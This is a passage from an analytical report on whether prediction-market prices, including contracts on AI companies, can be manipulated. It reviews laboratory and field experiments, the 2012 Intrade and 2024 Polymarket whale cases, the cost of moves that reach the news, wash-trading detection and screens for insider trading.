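The order book remained more informative than the price. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but posted only 22 percent of the bids and offers. When a manipulator was active, the average price was 59 if the contract was worth 100 and 55 if it was worth nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. The balance of outstanding bids and offers still differed between the two cases, and the forecasters who earned the most followed it and ignored the price. Trading volume also rose, from about 16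 trades a round to about 26.

A cleverer manipulator could post misleading orders too, and Deck and colleagues leave open what would happen then.

The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 percent of their rounds, although an uninformed manipulator in Kyle's model expects to lose. They knew the outcome in advance, which may explain some of the profit. An outsider trying to inflate an AI company's odds would not have that advantage.

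Porter worked on all three experiments, so the different conclusions probably have more to do with the designs than with the researchers. Manipulators in the earlier experiments paid for their own trading losses. Each also benefited when the others pushed the price, so each had a reason to let someone else do the expensive buying. Deck's manipulators worked alone and did not pay for their trading losses. They also wanted to move the price away from the truth, whichever direction that was, so there was no constant bias for the other traders to correct.

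The unpredictable direction of manipulation cannot fully explain Deck and colleagues' result, because the 2008 manipulators had targets unrelated to the truth and still failed. Extra cash alone did not ruin prices either. But Deck and colleagues changed the manipulator's incentives, wealth and knowledge together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered most. They also ran only one session of each kind, with eight traders in each, and say they deliberately slanted the design in the manipulator's favour.

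The design is still useful for understanding motives. A company about to sell billions of dollars of shares would hardly notice losing a few thousand dollars on an event contract. If it wanted to look like the front-runner, its incentives would resemble those of Deck's manipulators more than those of Hanson's.

### The cost of suspecting manipulation

Whether manipulation does harm also depends on how people use the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 196 markets in 14 sessions at the University of Exeter. Each market had three contracts, one for each possible state of the world, and exactly one would pay. As in Hanson's experiment, half of the eight traders could rule out one false state and half could rule out the other. Four "managers" watched the trades and then voted on a policy. They gained 400 units if the policy matched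 the true state, lost 400 if it matched a false one and received 100 if they kept the status quo.

In just over half of the markets, two traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy matching the state they knew to be false. In seven sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other seven, the other participants knew only that there was an even chance that manipulators were present.

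| | Manipulators absent | Manipulators present |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew which | 93% | 75% |
| Others knew only that there was an even chance | 95% | 68% |

The table shows how often the true state's contract had the highest price. The manipulators mostly made the true and false contracts harder to tell apart by price, and did not reliably make the false one the highest priced. Choo and colleagues had predicted this from a model of how traders learn from prices. In the model, two manipulators out of eight traders can keep prices from revealing the true state, but cannot raise a false contract's price above the true one's. Even so, the manipulators earned 605 to 667 units on average, compared with 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

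Suspicion of manipulation led managers to make worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating. When participants knew only that there was an even chance of manipulators being present, prices in markets without manipulators still indicated the truth 95 percent of the time. But managers were reluctant to act on those prices, and gave up 37 percent of what the right policy could have earned.

Managers would have earned more by following the price, even in manipulated markets. At 68 percent reliability, the policy with the highest-priced contract was worth 0.68 × 400 − 0.32 × 400 = 144 units on average, against 100 for the status quo. Managers often ignored the price or voted against it, and on average earned less than if they had always kept the status quo. The same mistrust would hurt an informed dissenter in an AI market, because readers who have heard about manipulation may dismiss a price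 that is right.

### Random bets in real markets

Traders in laboratory experiments know they are being studied and have a few minutes to correct a price. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested ordinary bettors by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelling them. He compared each chosen horse with a control horse that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew a little extra money to the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero. Camerer concluded that some bettors read information into the bets and others did not.

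Racetrack odds depend on how much money is on each horse, because the winners share the pool, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds. Camerer's test therefore measured only whether other people followed the bet. In most prediction markets a purchase can't be cancelled, and the price returns to its earlier level only if someone trades against it.

In 2000, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 planned trades in two related presidential election markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that academics set up for research, and left their bets in place. The trades made up about 2 percent of total volume. Prices moved measurably at first but soon returned close to their previous levels.

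Fifteen bets are too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks. *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, reports an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where users write the questions and trade in a play currency called Mana. During the experiment, 100 Mana could be converted into a $1 donation to charity but not into cash. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to raise each market's price by 5 points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone, so any later gap between the raised and lowered markets could be traced to their bets. Each market had at least 10 traders, and the average was 27. AI was the most common topic, with 103 markets.

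The pushes were very cheap. Manifold sets prices with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. If the program starts with 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares, raising the price from 50 to 55 percent under its usual rule costs about 106 Mana, or just over $1. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where the push would have cost more than 200 Mana.

The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so 44 percent of the push had reversed in two months. The 60-day estimate is imprecise. Given the standard error, the remaining gap could be from about 3 to 8 points. The estimate also includes 46 markets that had already resolved, which ends any distortion. In the markets that were still open, 41 percent of the push had reversed.

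Some kinds of market corrected themselves much faster. The table gives the share of the gap that closed within a week. Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without trading. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Market feature | Markets with the feature | Other markets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
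| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| More comments than the median | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| More total volume than the median | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so prices may recover faster in busy markets for some other reason, such as easier questions. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, only 37 percent of the push had reversed after a week.

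Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack odds are harder to shift because bettors see similar races again and again and so largely agree on what the odds should be. In their simulated market with 11 traders, a 5-point push reversed by 40 percent when the traders held widely different opinions and by 52 percent when they all held the same opinion.

A repeat of the experiment used real money and ran between December 2024 and February 2025, after Manifold introduced a currency that users could exchange for dollars. It moved 110 markets by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap started at 8 points and fell to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, a reversal of 42 percent. Manifold then closed these markets, which ended the experiment a day early.

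### How a wealthy minority can hold a price

Field experimenters can't easily afford to become the largest trader in a market, but a simulation can include one. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with 100 ordinary bettors and a much richer one, a "whale". In each of 100 rounds, every ordinary bettor receives a noisy signal of the true probability, updates their estimate and places an order based on that estimate, the price and their available money. The price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer. The whale starts with an estimate that is too high and never changes it.

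The simplest version has an exact solution. Each order is proportional to the bettor's money multiplied by the difference between the bettor's estimate and the price. Let v be the true probability, w the whale's estimate, p the price and ρ the whale's share of all the money. If the ordinary bettors are right on average, the price stops moving when the orders cancel out:

(1 − ρ)(v − p) + ρ(w − p) = 0

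p − v = ρ(w − v)

The lasting error in the price is the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error. For example, if an event has a true chance of 50 percent and a whale with 30 percent of the money insists the chance is 80 percent, the whale holds the price at 59.

Smart and colleagues report that a whale needs about 40 percent of the money to cause a meaningful error. But in those runs the whale's estimate was only 10 points too high, so 40 percent of the money moved the price by about 4 points. A manipulator who wants a headline may be willing to buy at almost any price, which is like having an estimate of 100. By the same calculation, they could lift a contract from 30 to 37 with 10 percent of the money.

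The distortion lasts because the ordinary bettors dislike risk and have limited money. They bet more against the price as it moves away from the truth, but stop before fully correcting it. The market makers in Kyle's model have neither limit, and would push the price all the way back if they knew that the buyer had no information. The distortion also lasts only if the simulated whale keeps its share of the money. In a real market, that share would shrink as the whale lost money to well-informed bettors, unless it added cash or had other reasons to accept the losses.

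People in a laboratory may correct prices less well than these simulated bettors. Against the simulated bettors, a manipulator with a third of the money, the share in Deck's experiment, could pull a contract that should trade at 94 down to 63, or lift one that should trade at 6 up to 37. The price would still lean toward the correct outcome. In the experiment it barely did, though prices under the two outcomes differed by only about 10 points even when no manipulator was active.

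Simulations differ on how well a market recovers from a push when traders copy the price. Smart and colleagues found that moderate copying hardly slowed the recovery after a whale's push, while complete copying made the price oscillate and recover more slowly. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, any copying made the effect of the push more persistent. Reversal fell from 40 percent with no copying to 33 percent when traders gave the price a weight of 0.4 in forming their beliefs, 16 percent at 0.8 and zero when they relied on the price alone.

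The difference probably comes from what traders can learn from besides the price. Smart's bettors receive a fresh signal of the truth in every round, which limits how far a bad price can mislead them. Rasooly and Rozzi's traders start with opinions that only the price can change.

AI contracts vary in the same way. Traders betting on which company will lead a benchmark table can check it for new evidence every day, while outsiders may learn nothing about an unannounced release date for weeks. A manipulator's effect on the price of a release-date contract should therefore last longer, especially if traders assume that the last buyer knew something.

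### Applying the results to AI contracts

Correction may be harder in an AI market than in the laboratory markets. In Hanson's and Choo's experiments, the traders together always knew the answer, and all of them were free to trade on it. In a contract on a model release, the people who know the date may stay out of the market, and the remaining traders may have little information to pool. Rasooly and Rozzi's markets are closer to this situation. Those with questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find an independent estimate, corrected about twice as fast. This supports the idea that outside information matters, although the p-value was 0.10.

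Those 103 AI markets are the closest to a direct test, but Rasooly and Rozzi do not report a separate estimate for them. If AI markets are as noisy as the rest, an estimate of their one-week gap would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. That would be precise enough to show that a manipulator's trade still affects the price a week later, but not whether AI markets correct faster or slower than others.

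**Size of the market.** In the illustration of the Anthropic valuation contract, about $1,800 raised the displayed price by nearly ten points. The bets on Manifold cost $1 or $2 in the main experiment and about $16 in the real-money version. A larger market usually has more people ready to correct the price, but Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of the same size to last longer if it was more expensive to make, because others must spend more to reverse it and it looks more like informed trading. They have not tested this. They also made only one trade per market, and think a manipulator who bought repeatedly could do better. A very large price change might not last as well, because traders would find the new price implausible.

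Laboratory markets closed after two or three minutes, so they provide little evidence about contracts that stay open for months. Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets that had at least 30 days left and would resolve by the end of 2025. In those markets, 25 percent of the price push reversed in the first seven days and only another 6 percent in the next three weeks. They left out markets with later end dates as less typical of other platforms, but acknowledge that these may be relatively easy to manipulate. Their rule would have excluded the Anthropic valuation market, which allowed until the end of 2027 for an IPO. The experiment also does not cover the last days before a contract resolves, when a manipulator may want the price to hold for only a few hours.

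**Real money and play money.** Prices reversed somewhat faster in the real-money markets, but those markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, 43 percent of the push reversed with real money and 51 percent with Mana, Manifold's play money. The real-money estimate is imprecise, and the true reversal after six days could be anywhere from about 7 to 78 percent. Play money may not have made Manifold's users careless, since they also cared about their rankings and about giving to charity, and the site's prices were already well calibrated. Neither version had stakes like those on Polymarket, where a professional trader might spend a day investigating one price.

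The random bets on Manifold had no purpose, and people had little reason to investigate a $2 trade. A real manipulator would choose a thin market and a quiet hour, buy again when the price slipped, and perhaps post comments to justify the new price. These tactics should make the price change last longer. But a large purchase on Polymarket attracts people who examine the wallet behind it. If they persuade other traders that the buyer knew nothing, the price may fall back within hours. The reversal rates from Manifold could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for real manipulation.

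Rasooly and Rozzi's experiments are still a useful warning against relying on a single price chart. An informed purchase should on average move the price permanently, but three-quarters of the price change from an uninformed push also remained a week later. On a 5-point move, the two cases differ by only 1.25 points, while the standard errors imply that these prices typically moved by about 5 points a week for unrelated reasons. On these figures, a 5-point jump is only about 1.2 times as likely to have fully reversed after seven days if the buyer knew nothing as if the buyer was informed. A reversal after a bigger jump would probably be stronger evidence of an uninformed buyer, but each experiment used a fixed push size, so we can't tell from the results how much stronger.

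## Attempts to move prices in real markets, and what they cost

Rasooly and Rozzi paid about $16 for each attempt to move a price, even with real money. Someone with a stake in the published odds could spend far more. In 2012 an anonymous trader on Intrade, a prediction market based in Dublin, backed the Republican candidate Mitt Romney for US president and lost almost $7 million. In 2024 a French trader on Polymarket backed Donald Trump and won about $85 million. Observers suspected both of buying to make their candidate look stronger than he was.

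### The Romney trader

An Intrade contract paid $10 if the named candidate won. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day 2012, users noticed bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 percent of face value, roughly ten times the number on sale. There were also offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 percent. For hours, these orders kept Romney's price from falling and Obama's from rising. On Betfair, a larger exchange, Obama's price moved freely and mostly upwards. Users posted screenshots of the order book online that afternoon, but nobody outside Intrade could tell whether one person had placed the orders.

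Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, later examined Intrade's records of every trade, which gave account numbers but no names. They confirmed that the orders came from one account, which they call Trader B. Trader B put up about a quarter of all the money staked on Romney over the whole campaign, and a third in the last two weeks. On election night, Trader B spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes holding prices in place. At about 9 p.m., as voting ended in Colorado, the trader pulled out and Obama's price quickly rose to Betfair's level.

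Other traders had good reason to bet against Trader B, because Obama's price had been 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair for months. But to profit from the gap, they had to tie up money on both exchanges, deal in pounds and possibly pay Betfair 2 to 5 percent of their winnings. On election night, breaking through the ceiling would have taken more than $100,000, and traders could not send new funds to Intrade at short notice.

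Rothschild and Sethi consider three motives. Trader B may have sincerely thought Romney was underpriced, but should then have bought on Betfair, where Romney was consistently cheaper. They do not rule this motive out, because Betfair was harder to use, especially for Americans. The trader may also have been hedging an investment that would lose value if Romney won. But when Obama did badly in the first debate and his price fell from 71 to about 65, stock index futures also fell slightly, so a bet on Romney would have been a poor hedge for someone betting against the stock market. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that the trader wanted to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout.

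The timing of the withdrawal fits that explanation, since Rothschild and Sethi describe Colorado as the last swing state to finish voting. But about an hour later, when there were no more swing-state voters to encourage, the trader returned and supported Romney's price again at a much lower level. Someone who stubbornly believed Romney would win might well have done that. One-sided buying is not suspicious in itself, because 87 percent of the accounts that traded the two main contracts never switched sides.

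Trader B lost $6.88 million, but the expected cost of distorting the price was probably much lower. If Betfair's prices were right and Intrade's were off by 5 to 10 points, the trader overpaid by 50 cents to a dollar on each of about 2.06 million contracts, or roughly $1 million to $2 million. The rest of the loss came from betting on Romney, who lost. The 2012 presidential race cost more than $2.6 billion, so a wealthy supporter could have considered either sum affordable.

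The money probably bought no influence. Rothschild and Sethi point out that people already suspected manipulation before the election and could compare Intrade's prices with those on other exchanges. A distorted price is less likely to persuade people who can easily find a better one. Many AI contracts have no close equivalent on another exchange, which makes that comparison harder.

### The Trump trader

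Polymarket's estimate of Trump's chance of winning the presidency rose from 50 percent in early October 2024 to 61 percent on 24 October, according to Semafor's *French trader behind big Trump bets* (2024). Polls still showed a close race. Anyone could see that a handful of accounts had bought heavily, but not that they had the same owner. Polymarket contacted the trader and said that one French national with a background in financial services controlled the accounts. Lake (2024), in *Polymarket says one French whale is responsible for the lion’s share*, put the trader's stake at $28 million, while Semafor put it at $45 million the same day.

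Some observers thought the way the trader bought was evidence against manipulation. A CoinDesk opinion piece (2024) quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who argued that the trader was buying carefully to get as many contracts as possible for his money. During one ten-hour period, a single account made more than 450 bets against Kamala Harris, ranging from $5 to tens of thousands of dollars (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets*). A manipulator would usually want the price to rise, but the trader, who called himself Théo, told the Wall Street Journal that he split his orders to keep it from rising.

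DL News reported that on 25 October another user bought $3 million worth of Trump shares when few people were selling, and the price briefly reached 99 cents. By Levine's test this purchase was the more suspicious of the two, although a mistake would explain it just as well. If the buyer wanted a lasting effect on the odds, they spent a lot of money and achieved very little.

Before the vote, the Journal could not verify Théo's claim that he was betting his own money. He also denied having any political agenda. CoinDesk (2024) reported that Polymarket told the New York Times it had found no evidence of manipulation, but the exchange had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Several experts CoinDesk interviewed also saw little or no sign of manipulation.

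After Trump won, more evidence appeared in Joe Nocera's interview with Théo for The Free Press, which Packer (2024) republished as *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*. In mid-October, Théo had asked the polling firm YouGov to survey people in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin about how they thought their neighbours would vote, because he believed that some Trump supporters hid their preference from pollsters. Ashley Grosse, the YouGov manager who ran the survey, confirmed that he had commissioned it.

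Théo had already bet $30 million on Trump before he hired YouGov, because he thought the polls had missed Trump voters in 2016 and 2020 and would miss them again. When YouGov polled about 1,200 people in Michigan, they favoured Harris by 49 to 46 in their own vote but thought their neighbours favoured Trump by 52 to 37. The neighbour results in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were similar. Théo then raised his stake to $80 million, spread over 11 accounts, so the poll can explain at most the increase.

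The poll shows that he took the question seriously, but his analysis left out a large factor, the correlation between states. He reasoned that Harris needed to win all three states and had at most a 10 percent chance of doing so if Trump had a 60 percent chance in each. That is roughly right if the states are independent, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 6.4 percent. But polling errors tend to run in the same direction in similar states, and if the three states always voted together, Harris's chance would have been 40 percent.

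Théo was also reassured that his poll agreed with Polymarket's odds of 55 to 60 percent in those states. But he had bet on the states himself, so his own purchases may have helped produce those odds. The neighbour question implied that Trump led by about 15 points in each state, but he won each by less than two. Théo may have been an informed dissenter, as he says, or an overconfident bettor who happened to be right.

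### Why the results do not settle the motives

If the 2024 race was a coin toss, someone who bought Trump shares only to influence voters would still have had a 50 percent chance of winning. If Théo's own estimate of 90 percent was correct, his bet was 1.8 times as likely to win. His win is therefore weak evidence that he knew something, and weaker evidence that he wasn't also trying to influence voters.

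Trader B's loss is also weak evidence of manipulation. At a price of 30 percent, a fair bet on Romney loses seven times in ten, whatever the buyer's motive. Even a sincere trader who knew that Romney's true chance was 50 percent would have lost half the time, so a loss is only 1.4 times as likely for a manipulator betting at a fair price. The two traders' methods are better evidence. Trader B defended a price worse than Betfair's with large, visible orders, while Théo paid for research and tried to limit his effect on the price. This makes manipulation more likely in 2012 than in 2024, but a sincere, stubborn believer could have made either set of trades.

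The longer record suggests that manipulation rarely moves prices for long. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, who made the planned trades on the Iowa exchange, also studied about a century of political betting. Rothschild and Sethi cite their work as evidence that such attempts have historically been futile, and treat Intrade in 2012 as a possible exception. But the record is biased, because a successful manipulator whom nobody suspected would not appear in it.

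### The price of a move that reaches the news

These cases provide little evidence of how often sudden price changes get into the news or how much trading is behind them. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured both for 2024 and 2025 in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*. They collected 173.7 million Polymarket trades and 6,990 English-language news articles that mentioned prediction markets. They used a language model to help find sentences that quoted market odds, and two people checked a sample of 303. They found 1,582 such sentences and matched 918 to a specific market.

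Ibrahim and Zaki then looked for what they call dislocations, which are price moves of at least five points during a burst of one-sided trading. In such a burst, net buying or selling was in the top 10 percent for that market over the previous 30 days. They left out the last 48 hours before resolution, when prices move towards the final answer anyway, and found 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets.

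To see whether the press noticed, the researchers compared each market's weeks with a price dislocation to its ordinary weeks. In both kinds of week, they took the articles that might have quoted the market's odds and calculated the share that did. This share was about 33 percent higher after a dislocation. A difference this large rarely appeared when they shuffled the labels 1,000 times within the same topic and week. The rise was 27 percent when they counted only citations from days after the move.

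This does not show that the price moves caused the coverage. A court ruling or a debate can set off both trading and reporting, and Ibrahim and Zaki say that their method cannot rule this out. The size of the move also mattered less than they had predicted. A market's earlier trading volume, their measure of its prominence, was almost four times as strong a predictor of citation as the size of the move.

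Ibrahim and Zaki did not have historical order books, so they used completed trades to estimate the cost of moving a price. For each outcome's shares, they measured how far the price typically moved per dollar of net buying in hours outside the dislocations. They then calculated how much net buying would accompany a five-point move. The median was $21,773 overall and $8,144 for technology markets.

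Dividing this cost by the share of dislocations that the press cited within a week gives an index that they call epistemic leverage. Among the least prominent fifth of dislocations, the median cost was $5,171 and the press cited 0.55 percent. Among the most prominent fifth, the cost was $56,927 and the press cited 6.93 percent. Both rose by a factor of 11 to 13, so the index stayed between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million per cited move at every level of prominence. It varied much more by subject:

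| Subject | Median net trading with a five-point move | Moves that the press cited within seven days | Cost index per cited move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | $7,020 | 2.39% | $293,000 |
| Finance | $22,363 | 5.57% | $401,000 |
| Politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Crypto | $23,048 | 2.19% | $1.05 million |
| Technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.20 million |
| Sports | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5.58 million |
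| Weather | $16,488 | 0% | undefined |

The technology cost in the table differs slightly from $8,144 because it covers only markets that had dislocations and gives more weight to those that had many.

The index is an average over many moves, so a manipulator who spent that amount could not count on a citation. In technology, there were about 147 moves for each one that the press cited. The index also understates the cost of causing a citation, because the press would have quoted some of these markets anyway. If citations rise by a third after a move, only about a quarter of those that follow are extra, so technology's $1.20 million per cited move would become about $4.8 million per extra citation. This figure is rough, because the rise of a third is an average over all subjects and the two parts of the calculation measure citation differently.

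### What the cost figure leaves out

A manipulator who spends $8,144 on a contract owns shares that still have value. Suppose the money lifts the price steadily from a fair value of 30 cents to 35 cents. The buyer pays 32.5 cents on average and gets about 25,000 shares worth about $7,500, so the expected loss is a little over $600. If other traders believe the move and the price stays up, the manipulator may sell at a profit. Ibrahim and Zaki also say that the true cost of influence is only a fraction of the flow they measure.

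The actual cost could also be higher, because the figure describes net trading by everyone in the market over ordinary hours, while a manipulator may have to keep buying as others sell. Trader B had to keep filling other people's orders for hours on Election Day to hold the price. Ibrahim and Zaki found a measurable effect of trading on price for only 43 percent of the outcomes they tested. The medians exclude the rest, for which the market may have been too deep or the data too noisy.

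The sample also excludes the smallest markets, because each outcome needed at least 1,000 trades. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), half of the 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled up to March 2026 had a total volume of $5,817 or less. A few huge markets raise the average to $108,866. In a typical small market, far less than $8,144 could move the price by five points.

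The cost of moving a price is not evidence of intent either, because an analyst, an insider or a crowd reacting to the news would move it just as far with the same money. Ibrahim and Zaki did not try to identify traders, and they use the word "dislocation" to avoid implying manipulation. A low cost makes manipulation affordable and therefore somewhat more plausible as an explanation for a jump, but it also means that honest trades and mistakes will cause many more jumps.

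### Cheap to move, seldom quoted

Technology was one of the cheapest subjects in which to move a price, and the press seldom quoted the resulting price. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for patterns in 2024 data and tested them on 2025 data. The rise in citations after a dislocation did not replicate in technology, where citation was 27 percent above the baseline in 2024 but 9 percent below it in 2025. Politics, sports, finance and crypto showed a rise in both years. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters already cover product announcements directly and so have little reason to quote the odds.

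A contract on a model's release date should therefore be a poor investment for a manipulator who wants headlines. This weakens the suspicion that a sudden jump in such a market was a bid for publicity, since a trader with a large budget could get more coverage by moving a political or financial market. The suspicion remains, though, because the study counts only news articles, and a company or its supporters could post a screenshot of the odds on social media or show it to investors.

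The technology category also covers far more than AI, and some AI contracts fit better in other categories. A market on the valuation of Anthropic's IPO is closer to finance, which had the highest citation rate in the table, and a market on export controls is closer to politics. Trying to move prices for publicity is more plausible in these markets because the cost is moderate and there is a real chance of coverage.

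The press may also quote AI markets more often now. Ibrahim and Zaki's data end in December 2025, just after Kalshi's agreements with CNN and CNBC and before Polymarket's with Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. In 2026 journalists repeatedly quoted odds on Anthropic's IPO and on Jensen Huang's job at Nvidia. Ibrahim and Zaki do not project their rates beyond 2025, and their low figure for technology could already be out of date.

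### Fake volume

Wash trades, in which one person or a group acting together is on both sides, make volume a bad guide to how hard a price is to move, though people often use it as one. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29 billion shares worth $15.5 billion. Fake trading was cheap because Polymarket at the time charged no trading fees and did not check identities. It was also possibly profitable, because many users expected Polymarket to launch a cryptocurrency and reward active accounts with free tokens.

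**Method.** Sirolly and colleagues first gave each account a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its volume in markets where it had closed out at least one position, meaning that it had sold or offset almost everything it held. Wash traders usually close their positions so that they can use the money again, but honest short-term traders do this too. The second step separates the two by looking at whom they trade with. It repeatedly replaces each account's score with

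new score = ½ × (first score + average score of the accounts it traded with)

where the average gives more weight to partners with whom the account traded more. Two wash accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. An honest market maker who always closes positions, but trades only with customers who buy and hold, ends up at about 0.67 if those customers trade only with such market makers. The customers end up at 0.33.

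The last step sets a cut-off for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, that best separates accounts trading among themselves from everyone else. A trade counts as likely wash trading if both accounts score above the cut-off.

The method flagged 24.2 percent of all shares traded, and 14 percent of accounts had more than half of their volume flagged. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and was back at about 20 percent in early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45 percent of volume in sports, 17 percent in elections and 3 percent in crypto. Fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trades, so the average for the whole exchange is a poor guide to a particular AI contract.

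No list of proven wash trades exists to check these estimates against, so Sirolly and colleagues traced direct payments between accounts, which are strong evidence of a common owner. One network of 1,028 accounts had traded 792 million shares and lost only $511 in total. Their detection method flagged 99.9 percent of the trading within that network. It flagged none of the trading in another group, whose central account always kept a few thousand shares so that it never fully closed its position. Other wash traders could avoid detection the same way.

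The method also found nothing in the three largest markets, including those on Trump and Harris winning in 2024, because no cut-off separated the accounts cleanly enough. The research firm Chaos Labs had earlier estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential market. Since two methods gave such different results for the most heavily studied market, a market that isn't flagged may still contain wash trading.

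In a market on the margin of a Republican win in Pennsylvania, two accounts passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. This added about 656,000 shares of volume and took less than $15,000 of capital. The market was no harder to move afterwards, because the trades left no new offers to buy or sell. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers who studied the trades, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading, as this practice is called, adds neither liquidity nor information.

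Polymarket made the problem worse by reporting the number of shares traded as a dollar amount, so a share that sold for a tenth of a cent counted as a dollar. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election recorded 326.5 million shares, the fifth-highest total on the exchange, but the trades were worth only $2.6 million. Sirolly and colleagues classified 98.5 percent of the share volume as wash trading. If Polymarket still counted this way in 2026, the $319,365 of volume reported for the Anthropic valuation market was also a number of shares, and less money than that changed hands.

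Someone who trusts a volume figure inflated by wash trading will wrongly think that a sudden price jump took a lot of money, and that many independent traders saw the new price and accepted it. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, prices recovered faster in recently active markets, but that finding doesn't help if the recent activity was one person trading with themselves. Wash trading can also attract real traders, since Polymarket's home page ranks markets by volume over the previous 24 hours.

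Sirolly and colleagues recommend looking instead at open interest, the total value of shares that people still hold in unresolved markets. One person can inflate this too, by buying Yes with one account and No with another, but the money stays locked up and can't be reused to inflate it further. The order book remains the best guide to how easily a price will move.

Wash trades can create a price jump directly. In a market on an American football award, two connected accounts bought Yes and No from each other at 5.1 and 94.9 cents. Less than two minutes later, with no other trades in between, they closed the positions at 1.6 and 98.4 cents. If a thin AI contract had a bid of 40 cents and an ask of 60, Polymarket would display the last traded price. Someone with two accounts could then trade with themselves at 59 cents and raise the displayed probability to 59 percent. They would lose nothing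 unless a stranger took one of the orders first. Anyone looking only at price and volume would see a jump on heavy trading, but the order book would still show a bid of 40 and an ask of 60.

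## Searching trade records for informed traders

Sirolly and colleagues searched Polymarket's public record for wash trades, and others have searched it for insiders. Sethi points out in *Guessing Games* that anonymity protects insiders, but public trades let anyone look for accounts that seem to have known an answer early. In 2026 several researchers did this on a large scale, some examining individual bets and others whole markets or an account's full history.

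### Five signals for each wallet and market

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened Polymarket's markets from February 2024 to February 2026, a total of more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because a person may know one answer in advance and nothing about the others. The score for each of these wallet-market pairs combines five signals:

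- The bet is large compared with other people's bets.
- The bet is large compared with the wallet's own history.
- The bet made a profit.
- The wallet bought shortly before the event.
- The wallet's trading was nearly all on one side.

The account Magamyman is an example of what the screen is meant to find. It first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before news of the February 2026 attack, when the price implied a 17 percent chance. It made about $553,000.

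The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which won 69.9 percent of the time and made about $143 million in total. The average profit was only about $680 per pair, so few of the flagged traders resembled Magamyman. The study covers fewer than 50,000 wallets, so the flagged ones must average at least four flagged markets each. Several contracts on the same event would explain some of this, but someone who learns a single secret should appear only once or twice, which suggests that the screen also picked up many regular traders.

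### What the 69.9 percent win rate shows

Because profit is one of the five signals, flagged bets would win more often than average even if no trader were informed. Suppose 1,000 uninformed people each make a bet with an even chance of winning, each of the other four signals appears by chance in 30 percent of bets, and a simple screen flags anyone with at least three of the five signals. The 500 winners already have the profit signal, and about 174 of them will have at least two of the others. Only about 42 of the 500 losers will have at least three of the others. The flagged bets would then have a win rate of 81 percent. Mitts and Ofir's score is more refined, but a high win rate among bets chosen partly for winning is weak evidence of knowledge.

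A win rate also means little without the price. Someone who always buys at 70 cents should win about 70 percent of the time and break even. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper by Joshua Della Vedova, who found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, usually because they bought after the price had already moved. The traders flagged by Mitts and Ofir did make money, but profit was one of the things their screen selected for.

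Mitts and Ofir also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what results chance alone would produce. The 69.9 percent win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled results, but that number mostly reflects the size of the sample. With 210,718 independent bets at even odds, the standard deviation of the win rate would be only about 0.11 percentage points, so a gap of 6.5 points would be enough to give 60 standard deviations.

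The comparison is fair only if researchers shuffle the outcomes and then rerun the entire screen, including the profit signal, so that selection inflates the shuffled win rates in the same way as the real one. If they shuffle after choosing the flagged pairs, selection inflates only the real win rate. Even a fair test can only rule out luck as the explanation for the group as a whole. It cannot show that any particular trader had inside information, or that the winners were insiders rather than good forecasters.

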